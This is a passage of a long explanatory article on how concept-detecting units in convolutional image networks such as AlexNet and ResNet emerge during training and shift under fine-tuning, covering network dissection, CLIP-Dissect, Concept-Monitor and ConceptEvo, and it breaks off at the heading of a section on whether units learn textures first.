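# How concept-detecting units form during training and change under fine-tuning

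## What a concept-detecting unit is and how it is found

A convolutional neural network classifies a photograph by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units that each measure how well one pattern matches the output of the layer below. In the first layers, the patterns are edges and patches of color. In later layers, some units respond to things a person can name, such as dogs, roads or water. These roles arise during training without anyone assigning them, so researchers have to find them by experiment. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as "bedroom" or "street", contained many units that responded to particular objects, although none of its training labels named an object.

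### Units, layers and activation maps

A unit in a convolutional layer is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The network slides this grid across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum, with negative values set to zero, is the unit's activation at that position. The activations at all positions form the unit's activation map, which shows roughly where in the photograph the unit's pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every position, so a unit that responds to dogs can respond to a dog anywhere in the photograph. Many papers call a unit a neuron or a channel.

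Most of the measurements of how units change come from one network, AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has about 60 million weights in eight layers. Five are convolutional (conv1 to conv5), and three are fully connected layers that turn the convolutional layers' output into a classification. AlexNet is long obsolete as a classifier, but in 2012 a group of seven such networks cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest from 26.2% to 15.3%, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*.

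Conv5, the layer that matters most here, has 256 units, and each produces a 13 by 13 map, or 169 activations per photograph. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of images to see which patches affected a unit, and found that a unit at this depth depends on a square roughly 70 pixels wide in a photograph a little over 220 pixels wide. A square that size can hold a dog's head or a lamp, but usually not a whole room.

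### Training, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them in repeated steps called iterations. In each iteration, the network processes a batch of labelled images and produces a prediction for each, and a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and each weight moves a small step in that direction. This method is called gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 iterations per epoch. AlexNet, with batches of 256 images, takes thousands.

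A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point during training. Researchers who keep many checkpoints can later examine the network at each of those points.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a new dataset. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* describes the usual procedure, which is to train a network on a first dataset, copy all of its layers except the last, add a new output layer with random weights and one output for each new category, and train the resulting network on the new dataset. The units of conv5 therefore start with the weights they learned from the first dataset, and all of them can change during fine-tuning.

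The two datasets in most of these experiments are ImageNet, which labels objects, and Places, which labels whole scenes, such as kitchen, living room or coast. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The two main versions of Places are Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, with 1.6 million in 365. (These Places sizes are from the dissection experiments. *Places* (2016), the paper on the dataset, gives 2.5 million and 1,803,460.) An epoch of AlexNet training is thus about 4,700 iterations on ImageNet and about 9,400 on Places205.

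### Network dissection

In the 2014 work, paid raters looked at the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit, wrote down what the segments had in common, and marked the ones that did not fit. This method is too slow to label every unit of a large network, let alone at dozens of checkpoints.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the raters with a calculation. It treats each unit as if it were outlining a concept in an image, and compares that outline with one a person has drawn. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used the same procedure to study fine-tuning.

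The outlines come from Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images that the team assembled from several existing datasets. Its concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Color | 11 | 59,250 |

The official total is 1,197 concepts, but the rows add up to 1,376. Neither paper explains the difference; perhaps some words belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

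To dissect a unit, one first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activation maps, then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. For a conv5 unit, about 50,000 of some 10 million activations exceed the threshold, fewer than one per image on average. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally weak activations is at no disadvantage.

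The 13-by-13 map is much coarser than the labels, so the method then enlarges it to the size of the label image, filling in the new pixels by smooth interpolation between the old positions. The pixels at or above the threshold make up the unit's active region. Write M(x) for the active region in image x, and L(x) for the pixels that carry the label of some concept. The score of the unit for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

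IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars mean "number of pixels in". The top sum counts the pixels that the active region and the concept share, and the bottom sum counts the pixels that belong to either. Both sums cover only the images that have at least one label from the concept's category, so a photograph with no texture labels does not lower a texture's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Broden had three images and that a unit's active region covered 3,000 pixels of the first, 1,000 of the second and none of the third. Its scores for "dog" and "grass" might come out like this:

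| Image | Dog pixels | Shared with active region | Union | Grass pixels | Shared with active region | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,500 | 20,000 | 400 | 22,600 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 900 | 15,100 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Sum | | 2,500 | 17,500 | | 1,300 | 49,700 |

The IoU for dog is 2,500 ÷ 17,500, or about 0.14. For grass it is 1,300 ÷ 49,700, or about 0.03. The second image lowers the IoU for dog because the unit was active and there was no dog, and the third lowers it because there was a dog and the unit was not active.

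A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. Many units exceed this threshold for several concepts, and the method keeps only the highest-scoring one, called the unit's top label. The example unit is a dog detector. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. For example, a layer with ten dog detectors and one car detector has two unique detectors.

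A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a unit's active region is tiny by construction. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a unit's active region covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every active pixel falls on the concept. A concept that covers more than about an eighth of all pixels can hardly reach 0.04. The best detectors in networks newer than AlexNet, for buses and airplanes, score above 0.25.

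Because of the same arithmetic, the choice of 0.5% affects which labels units receive. When Zhou and colleagues kept a larger share of each unit's activations, more units received general labels such as colors and textures. One unit that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses were both labeled as detectors of brown. Changing the IoU cutoff affects how many detectors each network has, but the ranking of the networks stays stable.

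### How far to trust a label

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment, using an AlexNet trained on Places205. Raters had found 194 of its 256 conv5 units interpretable. For those units, a second group of raters accepted 71% of the labels from dissection, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the longer paper's breakdown of conv5, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels, so claims about object detectors are better supported than claims about texture detectors.

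Concepts line up with individual units, at least in AlexNet, which makes it worthwhile to follow one unit through training. The 256 activations at one position of conv5 are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. A random rotation of that space yields 256 new coordinates, each a mixture of all the old units, and loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. If concepts lay in every direction, the mixtures would match them as well as the units do, but Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer unique detectors after the rotation. Rotation barely affected accuracy when the team later retrained the upper layers of a Places365 network, which reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

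Dissection misses some of the concepts a network represents. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets no suitable label, because Broden has no such concept. A unit for one kind of chair leg may score too low on "chair" to count as a detector. Dissection will also miss a concept that several units represent only jointly.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) object to the word "detector". Using ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, they measured the share of a class's images that activated each sampled unit more strongly than any image from another class did. The highest share in the three layers they studied was 8%, for a unit that favored monarch butterflies. They also looked at the 60 images that most activated the unit with the highest dissection score for "bus" in each of three network-and-dataset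 combinations. None of these units met the older standard, which requires at least three quarters of those images to show the same thing.

The bus test is a little harsh, since ImageNet gives each photograph one label and a street scene with a bus in it may be labelled as something else. Even so, a "dog detector" found by dissection may barely respond to many dogs, and it may respond to other things too. Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses and matches them to the labelled concept that fits best, so the name means only that the unit's strongest responses overlap with dogs better than with anything else in Broden.

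### The training task shapes the vocabulary

Networks with the same architecture learn different sets of detectors when trained on different datasets. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in two trained AlexNets, each with 256 units in conv5. The network trained on ImageNet had 49 detectors, covering 21 objects, and the one trained on Places had 81, covering 40. The most common label was dog in the ImageNet network and water in the Places network.

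More object detectors appear in the network trained without object labels, and the usual explanation is that scenes consist of objects. When the 2014 team removed as much as they could from pictures of bedrooms while the network still recognized them as bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases. Bed detectors help a network tell bedrooms from kitchens, and the same detector can help it recognize hotel rooms and dormitories. ImageNet training rewards finer distinctions within a narrower range, which would explain why so many of the detectors it produces are for dogs.

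The advantage of training on Places is more consistent for the variety of detectors than for their number. In ResNet, a much deeper network, Zhou and colleagues counted 858 object detectors after training on ImageNet and 774 after training on Places, but the Places detectors covered more objects (84 versus 75). Other training tasks also affect which detectors form. A version of AlexNet trained to add color to gray photographs had almost no color detectors, as expected given that its input contained no color.

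These counts all describe networks after training has stopped, so they don't show how detectors form or whether they last. Each of the 81 object detectors in the Places network began as a grid of random numbers, and further training could turn it into something else. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show a unit that detected roads before it detected cars, and another that switched from detecting dogs to detecting waterfalls when its network went from training on objects to training on scenes.

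## How to compare a unit with itself across checkpoints

The *Network Dissection* project page shows a unit that detected roads and later detected cars. Interpreting this as a change in the unit assumes that it is the same unit both times and that its label changed because the unit did. The first assumption is safe within a single training run. The second is less certain, because dissection labels each unit with only its best-scoring concept, which can change even when the unit barely does.

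### What makes it the same unit

Within one training run, a unit's index (its number in the layer's list) is enough to identify it. Unit 74's weights at one iteration are its weights from the previous iteration plus one small step of gradient descent, and it still feeds the same connections in the next layer. The index also identifies the same unit after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the trained layers.

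Units can't be matched by index between two networks that started from different random weights, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 74 and 108 of conv5, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, would not change the network's output for any photograph, and nothing in training favors a particular order. A car detector with index 74 in one network could have any index in another, or several units could share its role. Zhou and colleagues trained their Places205 AlexNet three more times from new random weights. They found similar numbers of detectors in each run, but could not have compared the runs index by index.

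Even within a run, an index guarantees only that a unit's weights at one checkpoint developed from its weights at an earlier one, not that the unit still detects the same concept. If a dog detector and a water detector gradually traded roles during fine-tuning, tracking by index would record two changes, although the layer as a whole would detect the same concepts as before.

### Repeated dissection

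The simplest way to track a unit is to dissect the network again at every checkpoint, recomputing the unit's activation threshold, IoUs and top label. A unit's activations can grow or shrink during training, so reusing an old threshold could make its active region expand or disappear even if the unit still detects the same concept.

The result is a history of the unit's labels. For example, when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a network from ImageNet to Places, unit 15 started as a detector of white dogs. Its top label then changed to "white" and "crystalline", and finally to "waterfall".

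Some of the flips in such a history may be artefacts. Here is an invented example:

| Checkpoint | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "white" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.051 | 0.049 | dog |
| Later | 0.046 | 0.050 | white |

The unit's overlap with dogs fell by a tenth, and its overlap with white hardly changed. That was enough to switch its label from "dog" to "white", so its history now shows a dog detector that became a color detector. The unit could have responded to white dogs all along, with the two labels nearly tied.

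The 0.04 cutoff causes a similar problem. A unit whose IoU falls from 0.041 to 0.039 stops counting as a detector, and if it was the only one for its concept, the layer loses a unique detector. But a unit whose IoU with "bus" falls from 0.25 to 0.05 can still count as a bus detector, in which case the history shows no change.

These cases matter because a typical unit seems to score close to the cutoff of 0.04. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) report the average IoU of the top label in several networks trained on Places. It was 0.05 in ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet, and 0.03 in AlexNet, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.02. They used only one of Broden's component datasets, so the averages for all of Broden may differ somewhat. The philosophical critique *Artificial Neural Nets and the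 Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cutoff surprisingly low and notes that the inventors of dissection gave no reason for it. The second complaint is fair, but 0.04 is harder to reach than it looks because the active region is small. Any cutoff near the middle of the scores would cause the same trouble for tracking.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how the risk of a wrong label depends on the gap between the best concept and the runner-up. They treat the probe images (the images used to label units, such as Broden) as a random sample from a larger population, and ask how likely the sample is to put the wrong concept on top. For IoU and several other scores, this probability p has an upper bound of the form

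p ≤ C × exp(−Δ²N ÷ 4Q²)

where C is the number of concepts, N the number of probe images, Δ the best concept's true lead over the others, and Q a constant that depends on the type of score. Because the lead enters as a square, a lead one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many images. With 1,197 concepts and a 5% risk of error, their formula for IoU asks for about 54,000 relevant images to secure a lead of 0.02, which is nearly all of Broden. A lead of 0.002, like the one between "dog" and "white" above, would take more than five million. These are worst-case figures, and the analysis treats each image as one yes-or-no observation, whereas dissection counts pixels. In practice, far fewer images should be enough. But near-ties are clearly the labels to trust least.

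As a remedy, Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the probe images. They label the unit 100 times, each time on a new set of the same size drawn from the original set with repeats allowed. They then list the most frequent labels, adding one at a time until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. In a test on ResNet-50, a larger ResNet, labels from dissection varied less from sample to sample than labels from a newer method, CLIP-Dissect. If a unit's list contains both "dog" and "white" at both checkpoints, there is no good evidence of a switch, even if the label that comes first changes.

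### The choice of images and activations

A unit's label can also change without any change in its weights, if the researcher changes the probe images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, dissected the same ResNet-18, trained on Places365, with two of the datasets that make up Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). In both cases, 123 units exceeded the 0.04 cutoff. About half of these units received very different labels from the two datasets. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the supplement.

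| Unit | Label with ADE20k (IoU) | Label with Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

One possible explanation is that these units respond to two things, each common in only one dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since many of the scores are exactly zero, at least partly because the datasets use different words. Pascal labels a bus "bus" and ADE20k labels it "autobus", so no unit can score above zero for "bus" on ADE20k. The datasets also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

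Using the same probe images at every checkpoint avoids false switches of this kind, but the recorded history still depends on which images are chosen. If a unit switched from detecting pool tables to detecting horses during training, a researcher whose probe set had hardly any horses could miss the change or label the unit with the wrong new concept.

Labels also depend on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues noticed earlier that keeping a larger share of a unit's activations leads to more general labels. La Rosa and colleagues tested this on 100 units, with thresholds that kept between the top 0.5% and the top 50% of activations. (Their labels could combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or sky".) As the share grew, color labels became more common and object labels rarer. Concept size alone doesn't seem to explain these opposite trends. Larger active regions overlap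 more with large concepts, but colors and objects cover similar areas on average. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that units respond to different concepts at different strengths.

The weaker activations also affect the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's activations into five bands by strength and removed one band at a time. Removing any of the four stronger bands changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of the network's predictions. Removing only the activations that dissection examines changed 12.9%. So a unit could change in ways that affect the network's predictions while its strongest responses, and hence its label, stay the same.

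The same team ran its method on untrained networks. Every band received labels made of colors, or of colors and very common concepts such as sky. The team calls these default labels, because the search returns them when activations are random. A color label at an early checkpoint may therefore not mean that the unit has learned a color.

### CLIP-Dissect and Concept-Monitor

One way to avoid sudden flips is to describe a unit by all of its scores instead of its top label. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) does this by giving each unit a position on a map of concepts. It is designed to work with any labelling method that produces scores, including dissection, but its main experiments use CLIP-Dissect.

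CLIP is a pair of networks trained on photographs and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching images and texts close together. To score how well the word "waterfall" fits a photograph, researchers multiply their two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. With these scores, a person no longer has to outline each concept in each image.

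Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP to label units in three steps:

1. Compute how well every word in a list fits every probe image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and average each of the unit's activation maps into a single number, so that the unit has one activation per image.
3. Find the word whose fit across the images best matches the unit's activations.

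The third step needs a formula for "best matches", and the choice turns out to matter a great deal. The one they prefer, called SoftWPMI, gives a word t the score

Σ log(1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over all probe images x, where p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for image x, and m(x) is the image's weight. The weight is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, declines evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. An image with zero weight contributes log 1 = 0. An image with a weight close to one contributes roughly log p(t|x), which is strongly negative if the word fits badly. A word therefore scores well only if it suits nearly all of the top 100 images. The last term lowers the score of words that would suit the top images of many units, and λ (1 in the experiments) sets the size of this penalty.

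CLIP-Dissect's penalty depends on p(t), which it estimates from the other units in the same layer. If many of those units become dog detectors between two checkpoints, the penalty for "dog" rises, and a unit that has not changed may receive a different label.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the correct labels are known. For example, the unit for sea lions should get the label "sea lion". When they used the ImageNet class names as the word list, accuracy depended heavily on the probe images and the formula.

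| Probe images | Cosine similarity | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 15.9% | 95.0% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 training images | 8.5% | 46.2% |

(Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.)

On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with Broden as both the images and the word list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of the output units correctly and network dissection 44%. Hidden units have no official names to check against, so the CLIP-Dissect paper relied on its authors' own judgment of the labels for 500 random hidden units. They found a good match for 65.5% on average.

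CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map, so it loses the information about where in the image the unit was active. It can also label units with concepts that are absent from the probe images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, but with its images as the probe set, the method still gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 output units for dog breeds. A label may therefore rest on CLIP's associations between images and words, without any picture of the concept. The method's speed is a great advantage for tracking, since a training run may have dozens of checkpoints. It labels five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while dissection takes more than four hours.

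Concept-Monitor turns the scores into a position. Let f(w<sub>i</sub>) be CLIP's vector for concept number i, and let s<sub>i</sub> be the unit's score for that concept. The position u of the unit is a weighted average of all the concept vectors:

u = Σ λ<sub>i</sub> f(w<sub>i</sub>), where λ<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub>/T) ÷ Σ exp(s<sub>j</sub>/T)

The formula for the weights is called a softmax. It makes every weight positive, makes the weights add up to one, and gives higher scores more weight. It is unrelated to the λ in SoftWPMI. The constant T, called the temperature, determines how strongly the highest scores dominate.

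Take the near-tie between "dog" and "white" again, and suppose these were the only two concepts. The unit then sits somewhere on the line between the two words, and the weight of "dog" fixes the place:

| Temperature | Weight of "dog", earlier | Weight of "dog", later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

At the lowest temperature, the position jumps almost as abruptly as the label did. At 0.01, the unit moves about a seventh of the way from "dog" to "white", which describes the change more fairly. At 0.5, it hardly moves, and it would hardly move after a large change either. With a real word list, over a thousand poorly fitting concepts also receive a little weight each and pull every unit toward the middle of the map.

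Khan and colleagues also summarize a whole layer by its anchor distance. One picks a set of concepts that the network ought to represent, called anchors, finds the unit closest to each anchor, and averages these distances:

d = (1 ÷ number of anchors) × Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> ‖u<sub>j</sub> − f(a<sub>i</sub>)‖

Here a<sub>i</sub> is an anchor, u<sub>j</sub> is the position of unit j, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between them. The anchors in most of the experiments are the Broden labels. The anchor distance is small when most concepts have a unit nearby, which means the units are diverse, and large when the units are bunched together. Like the number of unique detectors, this measure ignores duplicates, because ten units near "dog" are no better than one. Unlike that count, it has no cutoff, so it changes gradually. It doesn't track individual units, so it would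 stay the same if two of them traded places.

Khan and colleagues used these tools to follow a ResNet-18 from its early pattern detectors to its later object detectors. When they tested different temperatures, the anchor distance stayed almost flat throughout training at 0.5 and varied most at 0.01, the value they chose. That choice is sensible for a monitoring tool, but the size of the change in anchor distance depends partly on the settings. Comparisons are meaningful only at the same temperature and with the same scoring formula. Even within the paper, some experiments use 0.01 with one formula and others use 0.1 with another.

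Concept-Monitor still needs a cutoff to count interpretable units, which are those whose best score is high enough for the label to be meaningful. Moving the cutoff changed the counts but not the broad pattern, in which later layers had more interpretable units and more complex concepts.

A unit's position can be ambiguous. A unit that responds equally to dogs and to waterfalls lands between the two words, and so does a unit that responds to something intermediate. The paper's maps also distort positions somewhat, because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Distances in the original space better measure how far a unit has moved.

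### ConceptEvo

All of the methods so far describe units with words. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConceptEvo, which instead uses the images that activate each unit. If two units respond most strongly to the same images, they probably detect the same thing, even if they belong to different networks. ConceptEvo can therefore compare networks with separate training runs and different architectures, which matching units by index cannot do.

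The procedure starts from one fully trained network, the base model:

1. For each unit of the base model, find the ten images that activate it most strongly.
2. For each image, list the units that have it among their ten, shuffle the list, and pair up neighbors. After many repetitions, units that share many images have formed many pairs.
3. Give every unit a random position in a 30-dimensional space, then use gradient descent to move paired units together and randomly chosen units apart.
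4. Give every image a position too, such that the average position of a unit's ten images falls as close as possible to the unit itself.
5. To place a unit from another checkpoint or another network, find its own ten top images and average their positions.

The third step borrows from word2vec, a well-known method that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. For a pair of units n and m, gradient descent minimizes

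−log σ(v<sub>n</sub>·v<sub>m</sub>) − Σ log(1 − σ(v<sub>n</sub>·v<sub>r</sub>)) − Σ log(1 − σ(v<sub>m</sub>·v<sub>r</sub>))

where v is a unit's position, the dot stands for the inner product (multiply entry by entry and add), and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the paired units point in the same direction. The two sums run over randomly chosen units r, three for each pair, and are small when those units point elsewhere. Without these sums, all the units could collapse onto one spot.

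Images link the networks because a new network's units, which have no position on the map, respond to images that do. An image receives its position directly only if it is among the top ten images for some base unit. Park and colleagues therefore use a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images, which makes overlaps more likely. They place the remaining images according to which units those images activate together. Adding a new checkpoint takes about an hour, less time than one epoch of training takes for ConvNeXt, the most modern network they studied.

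Park and colleagues recruited 260 people online to test whether neighbors on this map have something in common. Each person completed nine tasks. Each task showed six units, each represented by nine image patches that activated it strongly. Five of the units came from one cluster on the map, and the sixth was a random intruder. The participants, who did not know about the intruders, selected the units that seemed to belong together and described what those units had in common.

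The researchers scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 means that people picked members of the cluster no more readily than intruders, and 1 means that they separated the two perfectly. The AUC was 0.90 for clusters within the base model and 0.86 for clusters that mixed different networks and epochs, so people could tell members from intruders almost as well when the map extended beyond the base model.

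The participants' descriptions show a weaker effect. Park and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions of the same cluster were, using a language model that compares the meanings of phrases:

| Source of the units | Average similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|
| All descriptions, regardless of cluster | 0.28 |
| Clusters from different networks and epochs | 0.38 |
| Clusters from different epochs of one network | 0.40 |
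| Clusters from the base model | 0.40 |
| Groups picked by hand | 0.455 |

The clusters that span networks are a little more than halfway from the general average to the groups picked by hand.

This is good evidence that nearby units tend to look alike to people. It is weaker evidence about the path of a single unit, since a random intruder is easy to spot, and nobody asked the participants whether a unit's movement from one checkpoint to the next made sense. (A separate experiment, in which Park and colleagues undid changes in units, tested whether the changes affected predictions.)

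The map also reflects the way the base model groups images. An early unit that responds to any brown, furry texture will have many dogs among its top images, so it may appear near the trained network's dog detectors long before it responds differently to dogs and rugs. The map also uses only ten of 120,000 images to place each unit, a much smaller share of the unit's behavior than the 0.5% of activations that dissection examines. If three of those ten images change, the unit's position shifts, even if its responses to all other images stay the same.

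### How many labels would change anyway

Suppose 54% of the units in a layer have the same label before and after fine-tuning, close to what Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many labels would match by chance and how many would change if the original training continued.

Chance agreement can be substantial when a few labels are very common. Imagine that someone shuffled the labels at the second checkpoint among the units at random. A unit would then have the label "dog" at both checkpoints with a probability equal to the share of dog labels at the first times the share at the second. Adding up these products for all concepts gives the expected agreement:

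expected agreement = Σ (share of concept c at the first checkpoint × share at the second)

Suppose 40% of a layer's units are labeled "dog" before fine-tuning and 20% after, while 10% are labeled "water" before and 30% after. Fifty other concepts have 1% each at both checkpoints. Even if a unit's label after fine-tuning were unrelated to its label before, we would expect 11.5% of units to keep their labels (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.115).

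A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. Here it gives (0.54 − 0.115) ÷ (1 − 0.115), or 0.48. The correction is small in a layer with many rare labels but can be large in one where most units are dog detectors.

The second comparison requires another training run to separate the effect of Places from the effect of more training. This run starts from the same checkpoint and continues on the original dataset for as many iterations as the fine-tuning lasted. If 46% of labels change during fine-tuning and 30% change during continued training, Places accounts for roughly 16 percentage points of the change.

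The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also has to match between the continued run and the fine-tuning run. Training usually ends with very small steps, and fine-tuning often begins with larger ones. A continued run with tiny steps would leave most labels unchanged, so comparing fine-tuning against it would overstate the effect of the new dataset.

Zhou and colleagues had much of what this control requires. They trained their Places205 AlexNet for 300,000 iterations and then continued to 3,000,000 on the same data. Using checkpoints from this run, they plotted the number of detectors of each type and traced six individual units. A comparison with fine-tuning also requires the share of all 256 units that changed label over a matching period of training.

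Requiring the new label to lead the old one by a minimum margin, or to last for several checkpoints in a row, can remove some false switches before counting. Strict rules will miss some real changes, particularly brief ones, so it is best to apply the same rules to the fine-tuned run and the control run and compare the counts.

### Why lost labels need not mean lost information

Even with all these controls, a loss of single-unit detectors doesn't show that a layer has lost information. A random rotation of conv5 removed 80% of its unique detectors but preserved all of its information.

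A layer with two units is enough to see how this works. Let unit A respond only to dogs and unit B only to water, and replace them with the mixtures

C = (A + B) ÷ √2 and D = (A − B) ÷ √2

A dog that gives A = 10 and B = 0 now gives C = 7.1 and D = 7.1. A lake that gives A = 0 and B = 10 gives C = 7.1 and D = −7.1. Unit C responds equally to both, so its active region is divided between dogs and water. If A had an IoU of 0.06 with "dog", C would have an IoU of about 0.03, too low for it to count as a detector. Unit D still responds to dogs, but no unit now detects water.

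The next layer can still recover the original values by adjusting its weights, because (C + D) ÷ √2 equals A and (C − D) ÷ √2 equals B. In conv5, each mixture combines 256 units instead of two, which blurs the labels much more, but the next layer can undo the mixing in the same way.

When Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer part of the way, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the angle grew. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

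Real training may do something similar. Zhou and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training. This network was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% compared with about 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. They guess that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its layers as it learns. They did not test this directly, but the result shows that a network can have fewer detectors without being less accurate.

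When a water detector vanishes during fine-tuning, the network may have lost the ability to recognize water, or it may have spread that ability over many units. Dissection gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, one can train a linear classifier at each checkpoint to recognize water from all of the layer's units together. If the classifier works equally well before and after fine-tuning, the information is still in the layer, although no single unit carries it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained such classifiers on a ResNet-18 to measure how hard each concept was to learn. Sparse autoencoders, small networks used to find concepts in combinations of units, can also help track a concept after its original unit stops detecting it.

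## When detectors appear and whether simple concepts come first

Zhou and colleagues dissected conv5 of their Places205 AlexNet at checkpoints throughout its training, starting from random weights. The standard run lasted 300,000 iterations, or about 32 passes through the data, and they continued it to 3,000,000 iterations, or about 320 passes. At each checkpoint, they counted the unique detectors in each of Broden's six categories. The counts show fairly clearly when detectors appear in this network. It is less clear whether units detect simple things first, and two teams that followed units through training came to different conclusions.

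### The first object and part detectors

Object and part detectors begin to appear at about 10,000 iterations. By then the network has processed 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through the data, and has completed about 3% of the standard run. (On the published plot this looks much later, because the iteration axis is logarithmic.)

Some units are faster. Unit 138 already detects snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, after about 626,000 images, or a quarter of the dataset. It probably helps that "snowy mountain" is one of the 205 categories the network is learning to recognize, so the training labels directly reward a detector for it. It probably also helps that the concept is visually easy, since white and blue areas that meet along a jagged edge are a good clue.

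The figure of 10,000 iterations depends on the 0.04 cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the first detectors would appear earlier. The best units therefore become recognizable at roughly 10,000 iterations, but they must have started learning before that.

Zhou and colleagues plot validation accuracy, the share of new photographs that the network classifies correctly, below the detector counts. They don't calculate how closely the two curves match. A close match wouldn't mean much, since almost anything a network learns will grow along with its accuracy.

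Comparisons between finished networks are more informative, but the results are mixed. When Zhou and colleagues used the last convolutional layers of several networks to classify other image collections, the networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better. The AlexNet with batch normalization doesn't fit that pattern, because it had few detectors but slightly higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version without dropout, which switches off random units in the fully connected layers during training. Its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with about 50.0% for the standard version, but it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, so the balance between the two can evidently shift while accuracy hardly changes.

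The three repeat runs ended with similar numbers of detectors and an accuracy of about 50.0%, so the final counts probably don't depend on one particular starting point. The timing of 10,000 iterations is less certain. It comes from a single run, because Zhou and colleagues compared the repeats only at the end of training.

### Do units start with textures?

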